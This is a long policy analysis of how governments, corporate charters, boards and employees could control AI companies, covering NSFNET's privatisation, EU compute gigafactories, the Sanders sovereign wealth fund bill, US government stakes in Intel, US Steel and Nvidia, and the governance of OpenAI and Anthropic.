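NSF built NSFNET in the mid-1980s so that universities could use its supercomputers remotely. From 1987 the non-profit Merit Network ran the backbone, the fast lines that connected regional networks, with equipment from IBM and lines from the telephone company MCI. NSF paid about $58 million for this up to 1995, and its partners contributed more. NSF's rules allowed only traffic that supported research and education, so companies that wanted to sell internet service had to build their own networks.

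In 1990 Merit, IBM and MCI founded a company called ANS, which took over running the backbone and soon carried commercial traffic on the same lines. Its competitors complained that it was profiting from a network that taxpayers had helped build. Congress loosened the restrictions on commercial traffic in 1992.

NSF then planned a handover that would not leave one company in charge. It arranged for four exchange points where competing networks could connect. It also gave the regional networks temporary subsidies to buy service from a provider of their choice. On 30 April 1995 it shut down the backbone, keeping only a smaller network for research.

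The handover brought many companies into the market, and the United States had thousands of internet service providers by the late 1990s. But the backbones soon began to consolidate, and in 1998 regulators made MCI sell its internet business before it merged with WorldCom. By then the government had little control left. NSF had paid for a service and did not own most of the network, so it had no public backbone to compete with the private ones. The EU's gigafactory contracts could have the same result, because they also pay for computing time.

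### Does public compute strengthen the same companies?

Narechania and Sitaraman warn that NAIRR could entrench the large cloud companies if the government simply pays them to serve researchers. Researchers might also get used to those companies' tools and find it harder to leave. A government can avoid much of this by owning its data centres, but it still has to buy chips. The European Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to help the gigafactories get hardware, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

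However, the purchases would add little to Nvidia's revenue. Even if the company received all €30 billion ($34.5 billion) of public and private gigafactory money, that would equal about a third of its data-centre revenue in the latest quarter. Buying chips directly also brings no revenue to Amazon's or Google's cloud businesses. And an owner can keep using its chips after a dispute with the supplier, while a customer who rents may lose access to them when the contract ends.

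The Human Genome Project also depended on a rival, because it bought many of its sequencing machines from Applied Biosystems, which had the same parent company as Celera. The parent profited from those sales, but Celera still lost exclusive control of the data. A public AI laboratory would be more vulnerable because it would need scarce new chips every few years.

Europe could also exclude the large cloud companies from the gigafactories. KI Bundesverband (2026), a German association of AI companies, wants to bar any consortium in which a non-European cloud giant has a dominant or controlling position. This would do more to spread control than a rule that only requires the data centre to be in Europe.

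### Can a public laboratory keep up?

The gigafactories are already late. Bids were originally due on 12 November 2026. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets the deadline for the first category at 4 February 2027, so that governments can finish approving their contributions, and El Derecho reports that the deadline for the second has been extended to 30 December. In Lupa.cz's *Sliby vs. realita*, a manager at a Czech bidder complains that another unexpected delay looks unprofessional.

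Some potential bidders also worry that very few European companies want to rent compute to train their own models, Fakti.bg reports. The tender is based on an even split between training models and running them, but industry experts put demand for training at about 30 percent. Cheap compute is of limited use to a region with few developers. A public laboratory would use the training capacity itself, but the gigafactory plan does not include one.

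Such a laboratory could be useful without leading the field. If training costs halve every eight months, the rate Goldstein and Salib cite, a laboratory that stayed a year behind would pay 2^(−12/8), or about 35 percent, of what the leader had paid. Its model could serve schools and hospitals, and would still be available if companies stopped publishing theirs. But private open-weight models are only about four months behind the frontier, so for now a public model a year behind would add little to what users can already get. It would also give the public no say over the most capable systems.

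To create a real public alternative, a government would have to put most of its chips and money into one laboratory, be willing to pay for scarce researchers, and keep funding the work through several changes of government. The Human Genome Project had public funding for 13 years, whereas CalCompute has yet to appear in a state budget.

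## Would government ownership give the public control over AI companies?

A government that can't match the leading AI laboratories could take a share of them instead. The United States already owns part of the chipmaker Intel, Senator Bernie Sanders wants a public fund to own half of every large AI company, and OpenAI has considered giving the government 5 percent of itself. How much control these stakes would bring depends on their voting rights, because a company can issue shares that pay the same income but carry very different numbers of votes.

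### Shares with and without votes

Suppose a company has 100 shares that all pay the same dividend. The founder holds 15 with ten votes each, and other investors hold 85 with one vote each. The founder has 150 of the 235 votes, about 64 percent, and so can choose the directors while receiving only 15 percent of the dividends. The table shows what would happen if a public fund took each of four kinds of stake. In the first two rows, the fund's five shares come out of the investors' 85.

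| The fund's stake | Fund's share of income | Fund's share of votes | Founder's share of votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 non-voting shares | 5% | None | 65% |
| 5 ordinary shares | 5% | 2% | 64% |
| A golden share that pays no dividend | None | None, but a veto over named decisions | 64% |
| Half of every class of share | 50% | 50% | 32% |

A non-voting stake works much like a tax. The federal government already takes 21 percent of corporate profits and gets no votes. Alaska's Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue, has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982, which reached more than $3,200 in 2022 (Schena, 2026, *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*). The dividend also gives them no say over the oil companies.

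### What the Sanders bill would transfer

The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026), which Sanders introduced in the Senate on 18 June, follows the last row of the table. It would impose a one-time tax of half a company's stock, paid in new shares of every class. The American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition* gives the example of a company with 100 shares, which would have to create another 100 and give them to the fund. The fund would then have half the votes (235 of 470). The company would also have to give the fund a matching share for each one it issued later, including those for employees, so that new shares could not dilute the fund's stake.

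With exactly half the votes, the fund could block anything that needs a majority, such as a merger, but could not pass anything alone. Shareholders rarely vote on what a company builds. They elect directors, who appoint the executives who decide which models to train and release. At most American companies, the candidates with the most votes win a contested election. The fund could therefore fill the whole board of a listed company if even a few other shareholders failed to vote. At a private company with a handful of investors, the other investors could vote together and force a tie.

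The fund might soon get a majority anyway. At Alphabet, for instance, a founder's ten-vote shares become one-vote shares when sold. If the founder in the example sold a single share under that rule, everyone else's votes would fall from 235 to 226 and the fund would have 51 percent. A company that tried to hand over too little stock would owe 60 percent instead of 50.

The tax would apply to companies with more than $200 million a year in receipts from AI data centres, AI chips and related equipment, advanced robotics, or models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, about half the number used to train GPT-4. Nvidia and the largest cloud companies would have to pay it, as would model developers, so the tax would cover the parts of the industry that are hardest for newcomers to enter.

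Companies would have 90 days to separate their AI business from their other businesses. Google would have to put its AI business in a company that shared no directors with the rest of Google, did not finance it and was not owned by it. The bill does not explain what to do with a product like Google's search engine, which has a large AI model built into it. The bill also would not separate the different stages of AI production, so Google's chips, data centres and models could all stay in one company, and Anthropic would still rent compute from a competitor.

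The deadline is unrealistic. AT&T needed almost two years to carry out a breakup it had agreed to, and Judge Brinkema heard that moving software on the scale of Google's ad exchange takes at least five years. The drafting is also inconsistent, because one clause postpones the tax until the separation is complete, and the next imposes it at the deadline if that comes first.

### Who would cast the fund's votes

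An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would vote the shares. The president would appoint its seven members with the Senate's consent, choosing four from a list drawn up by the Senate majority leader and three from a list drawn up by the Speaker of the House. One member would represent labour and another public safety or national security, and no more than four could belong to the same party. Members could not own AI shares, and they could not work for an AI company for five years after leaving.

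The commission would put as many representatives as it could on each company's board. These representatives would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, the environment and financial solvency, even at the expense of profit, and other shareholders could not sue them for doing so.

Voters would influence these directors only through the president and Congress. The commission would have to publish its votes every quarter, so people could at least check what it had done. But the bill does not stagger the members' five-year terms, so if all seven started together, a president with a friendly Congress could replace the whole commission at once. The president could remove members early only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, but the Supreme Court has been weakening this kind of protection. In 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two independent boards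 with similar protections while their lawsuits continued.

Sanders wants Americans to be able to slow AI down, but his bill bars the commission from using its votes in competing companies to coordinate their competitive conduct. If the commission told OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to delay their next models together, it would seem to violate that clause. It could still hold back one company while the others went ahead, but in Grace's game that is the worst outcome for the player who waits.

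### How the fund would pay a dividend

Senator Bernie Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that paying out 5 percent of the fund each year could give everyone in America more than $1,000. Five percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion, or about $1,020 each for 342 million people.

Under the bill, these payments could not require the fund to sell any shares, so the fund would keep its votes. Sanders told reporters that the money would come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not profitable, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders*. Because the fund would own only half of each company, paying it $350 billion in dividends would mean paying the other shareholders $350 billion too. The total of $700 billion a year would be almost as much as the $725 billion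 that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to invest in 2026.

A commission that insisted on such dividends would probably slow AI development a great deal. If it let the companies grow instead, it would disappoint people expecting $1,000. Once households relied on the money, they might oppose safety rules that reduced it.

### OpenAI's proposals

Earlier in 2026, OpenAI proposed a Public Wealth Fund in a policy plan called *Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age*. The fund would give every citizen a stake in the growth that AI brings, including people who own no shares. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has suggested that taxes on AI companies could pay for a universal basic income. Both proposals would share income but leave the companies' owners in control.

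Chivers (2026) reports that OpenAI is considering giving the US government a 5 percent stake in the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed the idea and suggested that other leading developers contribute similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint (2026). For every trillion dollars that OpenAI is worth, the stake would be worth $50 billion, or about $146 per American. A 5 percent annual payout would come to about $7 per person each year.

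A stake in OpenAI would give the government very little control over the company. OpenAI's non-profit foundation appoints the company's directors, so even voting shares would not let the government choose any. The stake might do more to increase OpenAI's influence over the government. Chivers thinks it could improve the company's relations with the Trump administration and prevent a public backlash. If the government held stakes in every leading developer, the Treasury would gain whenever their shares rose, which might make officials more reluctant to regulate them.

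Sanders told Roll Call and other reporters that he wants to go further than Altman by giving the public "the ability to stand up and say no". His bill would shift control over AI companies, but to a federal commission rather than directly to the public. OpenAI's proposals would mainly share income.

### Support and objections

The Sanders plan seems to be popular. In a June 2026 survey that Schena cites without naming the pollster, about seven in ten Americans agreed that AI companies should have to transfer half of their stock to a sovereign wealth fund. The question combined income with control, so some who agreed may have wanted the dividends without thinking much about who would run the companies.

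The American Action Forum, a centre-right think tank, opposes the bill. It expects government directors to pursue political aims and suppliers to worry more about their relationship with the White House than about the quality of their products. It also thinks companies could use their government directors to lobby for rules that keep newcomers out. If that happened, the companies the public half-owned would face less competition.

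The think tank also objects to common ownership, in which one investor holds large stakes in competing companies. It overstates the law by calling this generally illegal. Index funds routinely own shares in competitors, and the provision it cites bars a person from being a director or officer of two competing companies. But it is right that, in practice, representatives with the same goals at every company could easily end up coordinating, even if the bill forbids it.

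Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute doubts that the government can be neutral towards companies it partly owns, because it also buys from them, taxes them and investigates them. Leddy reports in *Sanders calls for tax on 'systemically important AI activity,' payable in equity* that DeHaven also distinguishes the funds in Norway and Alaska, which hold revenue from resources their governments already owned or controlled. Sanders responds in the bill's findings, which call AI a public resource because companies built it from humanity's collective work. That is an argument for compensating the public, but it doesn't settle whether a federal commission should run the companies.

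The bill might also fail in court. IANS (2026) reports that the Congressional Research Service has warned of possible constitutional challenges. One likely challenge is that the transfer takes private property without the compensation the Fifth Amendment requires. Supporters would reply that the transfer is a tax. BillTrack50's entry for the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026) lists no progress since the bill went to committee on the day Sanders introduced it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, Sanders will have to reintroduce it. Democrats will control the next Congress, but Trump could veto the bill.

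### What the government's shares have done so far

The US government has become a large investor without any such law. A Wall Street Journal report in Mint counts 43 deals for shares or warrants (rights to buy shares later) since Trump's second term began, costing about $30 billion. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* uses a count from the Cato Institute. Most of these companies produce chips, minerals, energy or quantum computers. Nobody manages the holdings as a whole, and the income has no set purpose. Other governments are investing too, as Canada has in the AI company Cohere.

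The largest US holding is in Intel. In August 2025 Trump called for its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, to resign over his past ties to China. Within weeks, Intel agreed to give the government a 9.9 percent stake for $8.9 billion, most of it grant money already awarded but not yet paid. Hindustan Times' *Trump administration eyes Nvidia equity stake amid China chip security concerns* reports that Intel described the stake in a filing as passive, with no board seat and no right to extra information. The government also agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters.

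The government's stake in Intel has done very well as an investment. It was worth as much as $61 billion before recently falling to about $41 billion. But it has given the government little formal power over the company. Trump's most forceful intervention, demanding that Tan resign, came before the government owned any shares, and Tan kept his job.

The government's golden share in US Steel gives it no income but considerable control. Trump obtained the share in June 2025 as a condition of letting Japan's Nippon Steel buy the company. The share lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters out of Pittsburgh, sending jobs abroad or closing certain plants early. That September, US Steel planned to stop processing steel at its mill in Granite City, Illinois. The Wall Street Journal reported that the commerce secretary told the company's chief executive that Trump would use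 his veto, and US Steel dropped the plan.

A golden share in an AI developer could work similarly, for example by letting its holder block the release of a model. It would cost far less than buying half the company, and could cover only the decisions that matter most to the public. But the US Steel share gives this kind of power to the president while Trump is in office, and citizens have no direct say in how he uses it.

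### How the White House influenced Nvidia without owning shares

According to [source], Nvidia's board seemed to have the final say over who ran the company when it ruled out Jensen Huang's return in November 2026, after his resignation. The board reversed its decision within days, on 23 November, after Trump and Vice President JD Vance intervened.

*Trump wanted Jensen Huang back at Nvidia*, by Haberman, Swan and Barnes, reports that Vance worked to get the board two things it would need: an assurance that the administration did not consider Huang a threat to national security, and a statement that he was not facing criminal charges. Only the government could have supplied these. The Straits Times' *Nvidia's board was no match for Trump or Jensen Huang's backers* reports that the board said afterwards it had acted on "input from senior levels of the United States government". Trump told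 CNBC that the board had done what he wanted.

Trump may have exaggerated his part. Haberman and colleagues say it is unclear how much pressure he needed to apply, and the board has not explained what changed. Many employees and investors wanted Huang back, and Nvidia's shares rose more than 31 percent on the day he returned, according to WFTV's *Nvidia board reinstates Jensen Huang as CEO* (2026). The directors may already have wanted to rehire him and needed only an official answer to the security question.

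Even so, they had good reasons to keep the administration happy. Nvidia needs export licences to sell advanced chips to China, and under a January 2026 rule the government takes a share of the proceeds from sales it approves. The Justice Department is reviewing Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face and running a criminal investigation into Megaspeed, a cloud company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. None of the accounts of Huang's return describe a threat to use these powers, but a company in Nvidia's position would see the risk of displeasing the administration without one.

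The Business Times' *Trump rewrites the lame-duck rules with flex on Nvidia CEO* (2026) observes that this intervention went further than those at Intel and US Steel because it concerned who should lead the company. Only a few senior officials knew about the weekend's talks. Members of both parties in Congress objected, and Democrats have promised to investigate. CBS News reports that Trump personally owns tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia shares. The White House says outside institutions manage them and denies any conflict of interest.

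Trump has since considered a government stake in Nvidia. The Business Times' *Trump administration weighs taking Nvidia stake* points out that the method used for Intel would not work, because Nvidia has no comparable federal grants to exchange for shares. A passive stake like the one in Intel would bring in dividends but add little to the influence the White House already has.

### How the Pentagon tried to change Anthropic's terms

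The government had less success with Anthropic. In early 2026 the Department of War wanted to use the company's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on excluding mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk and to invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct industry for national defence.

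Anthropic refused to give in. On 27 February Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced the supply-chain label, which could stop military contractors from using Claude in their work for the department. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon the same day. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, but in April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation.

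A government has more influence through procurement when the supplier depends on its money. Anthropic's contract was worth up to $200 million, less than 1 percent of its annualized revenue, which reached $30 billion in the same quarter. The company could afford to lose the contract, but the supply-chain label also threatened its sales to other businesses. Nvidia's dependence on the government is much harder to escape, because only the government can grant it an export licence.

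If a commission that agreed with the Pentagon had held half of Anthropic's votes, it could have tried to replace the directors who refused, which might have changed the result. Sanders wants the votes so that the public can stop companies from doing harm, but the government could use the same votes to remove a company's own limits on how officials use AI. In the worst case, this would make it easier for a government to seize power with AI. The bill relies on the commission's independence to prevent this, so it is a serious flaw that the bill only weakly protects that independence from a determined president.

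### Full nationalisation and the atomic precedent

A government could also take over the whole industry. In the United States, the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners fair compensation. If half the industry is worth $7 trillion, the whole would cost about $14 trillion, roughly twice what the federal government spends in a year. The president would also need authority from Congress. When Harry Truman took over the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, the Supreme Court ruled in 1952 that he could not do so without it.

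The US government has monopolized an important new technology before. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made the government the sole owner of fissionable material, the fuel for bombs and reactors, and of nearly all the plants that could produce it. The act also banned patents on atomic weapons and made most information about atomic energy secret by default. In January 1947, a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, whose five members the president appointed, took over the laboratories and factories the Army had built during the war.

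Congress could nationalise the nuclear industry fairly easily because the government had paid for it and already owned most of it. Companies still did much of the work under contract. General Electric, for example, ran the plutonium plant at Hanford, and Union Carbide ran facilities at Oak Ridge. A government that nationalised the AI industry would probably also have to hire many of the companies and engineers that run it now.

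The Act took atomic energy away from the Army and kept it out of private ownership, but the public gained little direct control. In late 1949 officials debated whether to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be a thousand times as powerful as the bomb dropped on Hiroshima. The commission's scientific advisers and three of its five members opposed a crash programme, but Truman overruled them in January 1950. Most of the debate was secret, so voters could not take part in the decision. A congressional committee oversaw the commission and had access to its secrets, but ordinary citizens had to trust that committee.

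The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies own and operate reactors under a licence from the commission, though the government kept ownership of the fuel until Congress changed the law in 1964. Congress worried that the commission's contractors would use their head start to dominate the new industry, so it made important civilian patents subject to compulsory licensing for the first five years. General Electric and Westinghouse, which had both worked on government reactors, still became the leading reactor suppliers. As with the 1956 AT&T decree, access to patents was not enough to offset the incumbents' other advantages.

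The commission now had to both promote nuclear power and make it safe. DeHaven sees a similar conflict in a government that both owns and regulates AI companies. In 1956 the commission approved construction of the Fermi reactor near Detroit, even though its safety advisers had doubts about the design, and it withheld their report from the public. Unions challenged the permit and lost in the Supreme Court in 1961. The reactor partially melted down in 1966, without a serious release of radiation. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave the job of regulating reactors to a separate agency.

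## Can company charters, boards and employees take power from owners and executives?

The US Steel golden share gave the president a veto, but a company can also write limits on its owners and executives into its own charter. OpenAI and Anthropic have both done this by letting a body that includes no ordinary investors choose all or most of the directors.

### Who can dismiss a chief executive

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware corporations, and Delaware law gives the board of directors authority over the company. The board can therefore dismiss the chief executive or forbid the release of a model. Shareholders can't do either directly, but holders of a majority of the votes can usually remove the directors, unless the charter gives certain shares the right to fill particular seats.

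At several of OpenAI's and Anthropic's rivals, founders hold most of the shareholder votes. Mark Zuckerberg has a majority at Meta, Larry Page and Sergey Brin together have one at Alphabet, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX. Directors at those companies serve only as long as the founders want them to.

Stopping a release is harder for a board than dismissing someone, because the board has to learn about the release in time. Directors meet a few times a year and get most of their information from the executives they are supposed to oversee. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, said in 2024 that the board had learned about the launch of ChatGPT from Twitter.

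### How OpenAI's board lost in November 2023

In 2023 a non-profit board controlled OpenAI's business. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion but had no seat on that board. On Friday 17 November, four of the six directors dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with them. The four were Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever.

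Within five days Altman had his job back, and three of the four directors who had removed him had agreed to leave the board. Microsoft had offered to hire Altman and any employees who wanted to follow him. It already supplied OpenAI's compute and had a licence to its technology, so it could have carried on much of the work itself. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees, including Sutskever, then signed a letter threatening to accept the offer unless the board resigned. Many employees also had money at stake, because they were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion and was unlikely to go ahead without Altman.

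The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman, but they couldn't make anyone work for his successor. They also explained so little that employees had hardly any reason to side with them. The law firm WilmerHale later concluded that the board had acted within its discretion, that Altman's conduct had not required his removal, and that the cause was a breakdown in trust, not concern about product safety. The crisis therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous model and published its evidence. Employees might support that, especially if some of them had raised the alarm.

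### OpenAI since the 2025 reorganisation

In October 2025 OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests. OpenAI's non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. The foundation also got the right to more shares if OpenAI's value rises more than tenfold over 15 years.

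The foundation has the sole right to appoint the company's directors and can also remove them. These powers don't depend on the size of its stake, so it would keep control even if new investors reduced that stake to 10 percent.

The attorneys general of Delaware and California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the reorganisation. They agreed not to oppose it in return for several conditions:

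- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not returns to shareholders.
- A committee of the foundation can order safety measures, up to halting a release that would otherwise be permissible.
- The committee's chair can't be a director of the company but can observe its board meetings.
- OpenAI must tell the Delaware attorney general in advance about significant changes to its governance.

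The committee's power to halt a release is a binding veto, so the arrangement is structural under the four-question test. It is weakened because the foundation and the company have mostly the same directors. At the time of the reorganisation, seven of the foundation's eight directors, including Altman, also sat on the company's board. Someone who approved a model as a company director could have to review that decision for the foundation. The conditions gave OpenAI a year to have at least two foundation directors who were not on the company's board.

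If the committee halted an important release, employees and investors could pressure it as they pressured the board in 2023. But OpenAI would now find it harder to abolish the committee, because two state officials could object.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed before selling shares to the public, describes five classes of stock:

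| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors | One per share | Yes |
| N | Strategic business partners | Almost none | Yes |
| F | A company the seven co-founders own | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Other employees | Limited matters only | No |

The trust is supposed to have five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. Its chair is Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health. Other appointees include Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

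NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the trust can't directly dismiss Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. It would have to elect directors willing to do it, and four of the board's seven members would have to vote to remove him. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reports that the trust appoints four directors and that the founders effectively control the other three seats.

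However, the trust may not fully control the choice of the fourth director. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, HeadTopics' partly machine-written version of an Associated Press story, says the trust nominates this director but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee to appoint or remove them. The founders are likely to control that committee. The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report, adds that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario's sister, will sit on it. If HeadTopics is right, a vote on dismissing Dario could depend on a director whom the founders had approved and the trust could not replace alone.

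The trust has also been slow to use the power it has. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that in October 2026 one of the four board seats the trust fills had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and Dario Amodei could break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. The post also says that the company must notify the trust before some important steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model. This gives the trustees time to object, but they would still have to persuade the directors.

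NPR reports that the founders can get rid of the trust if all seven co-founders and a majority of the shareholders with voting rights approve. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that founders and employees could join forces to do this during a dispute over whether to delay a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, also concludes that founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

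If the founders' 50.1 percent of shares counts towards that majority, the seven could dissolve the trust without anyone's help. Otherwise, they would need to win over employees or outside investors. In either case, a single founder could save the trust by refusing.

Once enough founders have left Anthropic, their special share would disappear and directors would serve three-year terms, with about a third up for election each year. A hostile investor would then need to win at least two annual elections to take over the board. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run the company at that point, but thinks its members look better suited to good corporate governance than to AI safety.

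### What stock-market listings change

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026) reports that the company raised $81.3 billion from the public offering and another $26 billion from businesses including Nvidia, Microsoft and Alphabet.

The new investors got very little control. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists about 1.7 billion ordinary shares, including some options, for the founders. That is roughly 13 percent of the shares outstanding, but the founders' special share guarantees them 50.1 percent of the general vote. Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use it, so any four can decide. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* contrasts this with SpaceX, where Musk alone has control. Sharing control among seven people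 provides a better check than giving it to one, although these seven have worked closely together for years.

The listing makes it more expensive for Anthropic to hold back a model. According to NPR, Anthropic's 5,300 employees hold an estimated $232 billion of its equity, or about $44 million each on average. If a delay caused the share price to fall 10 percent, employees would lose an average of more than $4 million each on paper. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days to sell, and the founders up to a year, so employees can't easily protect themselves by selling first. OpenAI's employees also had a share sale to protect in 2023.

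Anthropic's suppliers could apply pressure too. The company has committed about $895 billion to future purchases and leases, almost all for compute. It would take 13 years to bring in that much revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion a quarter. Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic's stock, though business partners mostly hold shares without general voting rights. Microsoft had no seat on OpenAI's board, but its compute and job offers still helped Altman return.

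Amodei takes the opposite view of the listing. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes a message in which he says that the money will strengthen the company's resolve and that Anthropic will take as long as necessary to make its systems safe. Anthropic can afford a short delay, since it had $132 billion in cash and short-term investments before the offering and $70 billion of its commitments falls due within a year. But nobody outside the company can hold him to the promise, and Mowshowitz interprets the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will not slow down by itself.

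OpenAI has not gone public yet. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reported the delay in September, and Ryan's *OpenAI Could Go Public In 2027 As Greg Brockman Signals IPO Readiness* reports that the company may list in 2027. The foundation could keep its right to appoint directors after a listing. Until OpenAI publishes a prospectus, investors can't know whether it will also propose new voting rights for Altman or anyone else.

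### What employees can force a company to do

The 2023 letter worked because nearly everyone signed it and the signatories could get jobs elsewhere. It restored an executive's power, but employees have sometimes used similar tactics against executives. In 2018 about 4,000 Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google let the contract expire and promised not to build AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in February 2025.

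In July 2026 more than 1,100 staff signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Two months later Amodei published an essay with nearly the same title, and Altman agreed with its call to pace development. The letter may have made this easier for them, but its effect is hard to separate from that of the summer's security incidents. The signatories had less bargaining power than OpenAI's staff in 2023. Even if all 1,100 had worked at Anthropic, they would have made up only about a fifth of its workforce.

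A union would give employees a more lasting organisation. In 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 Google DeepMind employees in Britain wanted to join the Communication Workers Union, partly because they objected to military uses of their work. In the United States, the Alphabet Workers Union has campaigned since 2021 without the right to bargain for Google's whole workforce. Even a recognised American union could not usually insist on negotiating over a model's release, because employers must bargain over pay, hours and working conditions but not over which products to sell. It could threaten a strike over pay while privately asking for a delay, but its members would have to want the delay enough to risk the value of their shares.

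Whistleblower laws protect people who give information to someone with more power. California's 2025 AI safety law bars frontier developers from punishing certain employees for reporting a substantial danger of catastrophe. These employees can report to the state attorney general, federal authorities or a manager who can investigate, and can sue if the company retaliates. Large developers must also run an anonymous reporting channel and tell anyone who uses it what the company is doing about the problem.

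The law goes further than ordinary whistleblower protection because the danger doesn't have to involve a crime. But it covers only employees who assess or manage serious safety incidents. An engineer on another team who noticed the same danger might have to rely on older laws.

Companies have also used employees' shares to keep them quiet. In May 2024 Vox reported that OpenAI could cancel the shares of departing employees who refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. OpenAI abandoned the practice after the report. A ban on retaliation is more dependable than a company's voluntary change of policy, although it can't make up for damage to someone's career in a field with only a few large employers.

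### Worker directors in Germany

Employees would have a formal vote if they elected some of the directors. For decades, Germany has required many companies to let workers elect part of the supervisory board, which appoints and dismisses the managers. At companies with more than 2,000 employees, workers fill half the seats, but shareholders can choose the chair, who breaks ties. Many smaller companies must give workers a third of the seats.

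Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining studied the one-third rule in *Labor in the Boardroom* (2021). Until August 1994, the rule applied to stock corporations of almost any size. A reform then exempted new ones with fewer than 500 employees, while most older ones had to keep their worker directors. Two similar companies registered a few months apart could therefore have different boards for years. The researchers compared companies registered before and after the reform. To check for other changes around the same time, they also looked at limited liability companies with fewer than 500 employees, which had never been subject to the rule.

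Jäger, Schoefer and Heining found that companies with worker directors built up more capital, both in total and per worker, and outsourced less of their production. Economists had often predicted that owners would invest less if workers could use their board seats to claim more of the profits. Wages were no higher, and there was no clear effect on profits. One explanation for the higher investment is that regular contact in the boardroom helped managers and workers trust each other over long-term investments.

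This is good evidence that worker directors don't necessarily deter investors. It also suggests that a third of the board seats gives workers limited power, since their pay didn't rise. The study did not measure safety, and its companies were much smaller than an AI developer. If the extra capital went into data centres, worker directors could speed up AI development. Directors elected by employees who each hold $44 million of stock might also vote much like directors elected by other shareholders.

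### Who can enforce these promises

Public benefit status mainly gives directors permission to put something ahead of profit. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, an Associated Press report published by La Nación, the law professor Stavros Gadinis uses Musk's purchase of Twitter as an example. Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders by refusing, Gadinis explains, but if Twitter had been a public benefit corporation, they could have considered whether he was the right owner.

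The public can't sue directors for ignoring the company's public benefit, because Delaware law says directors owe no duty to the people it is meant to help. Only shareholders can sue, and they must own at least 2 percent of a private company's shares or, in a listed company, the lesser of 2 percent and $2 million worth. At Anthropic's offering price, the listing cut the minimum from about $22 billion of stock to $2 million, or about 24,000 shares. That makes it easier for a charity or a pension fund to sue to hold the company to its mission. It would still probably lose, because courts accept an informed, disinterested decision unless no sensible person could have approved it.

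Similarly, the trust agreement lets the trustees act for the public but gives the public no right to make them do so. Anthropic has said that the company can enforce the agreement, as can shareholders who have held a large enough stake for long enough.

The White House accord of September 2026 covers much of what these charters cover. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI agreed to have internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee AI risks. Anthropic's board already has a safety and risk committee, and OpenAI's foundation has one that can halt a release, so the commitment to a board committee adds little at either company. An auditor could add more if it published its findings or reported them to the government.

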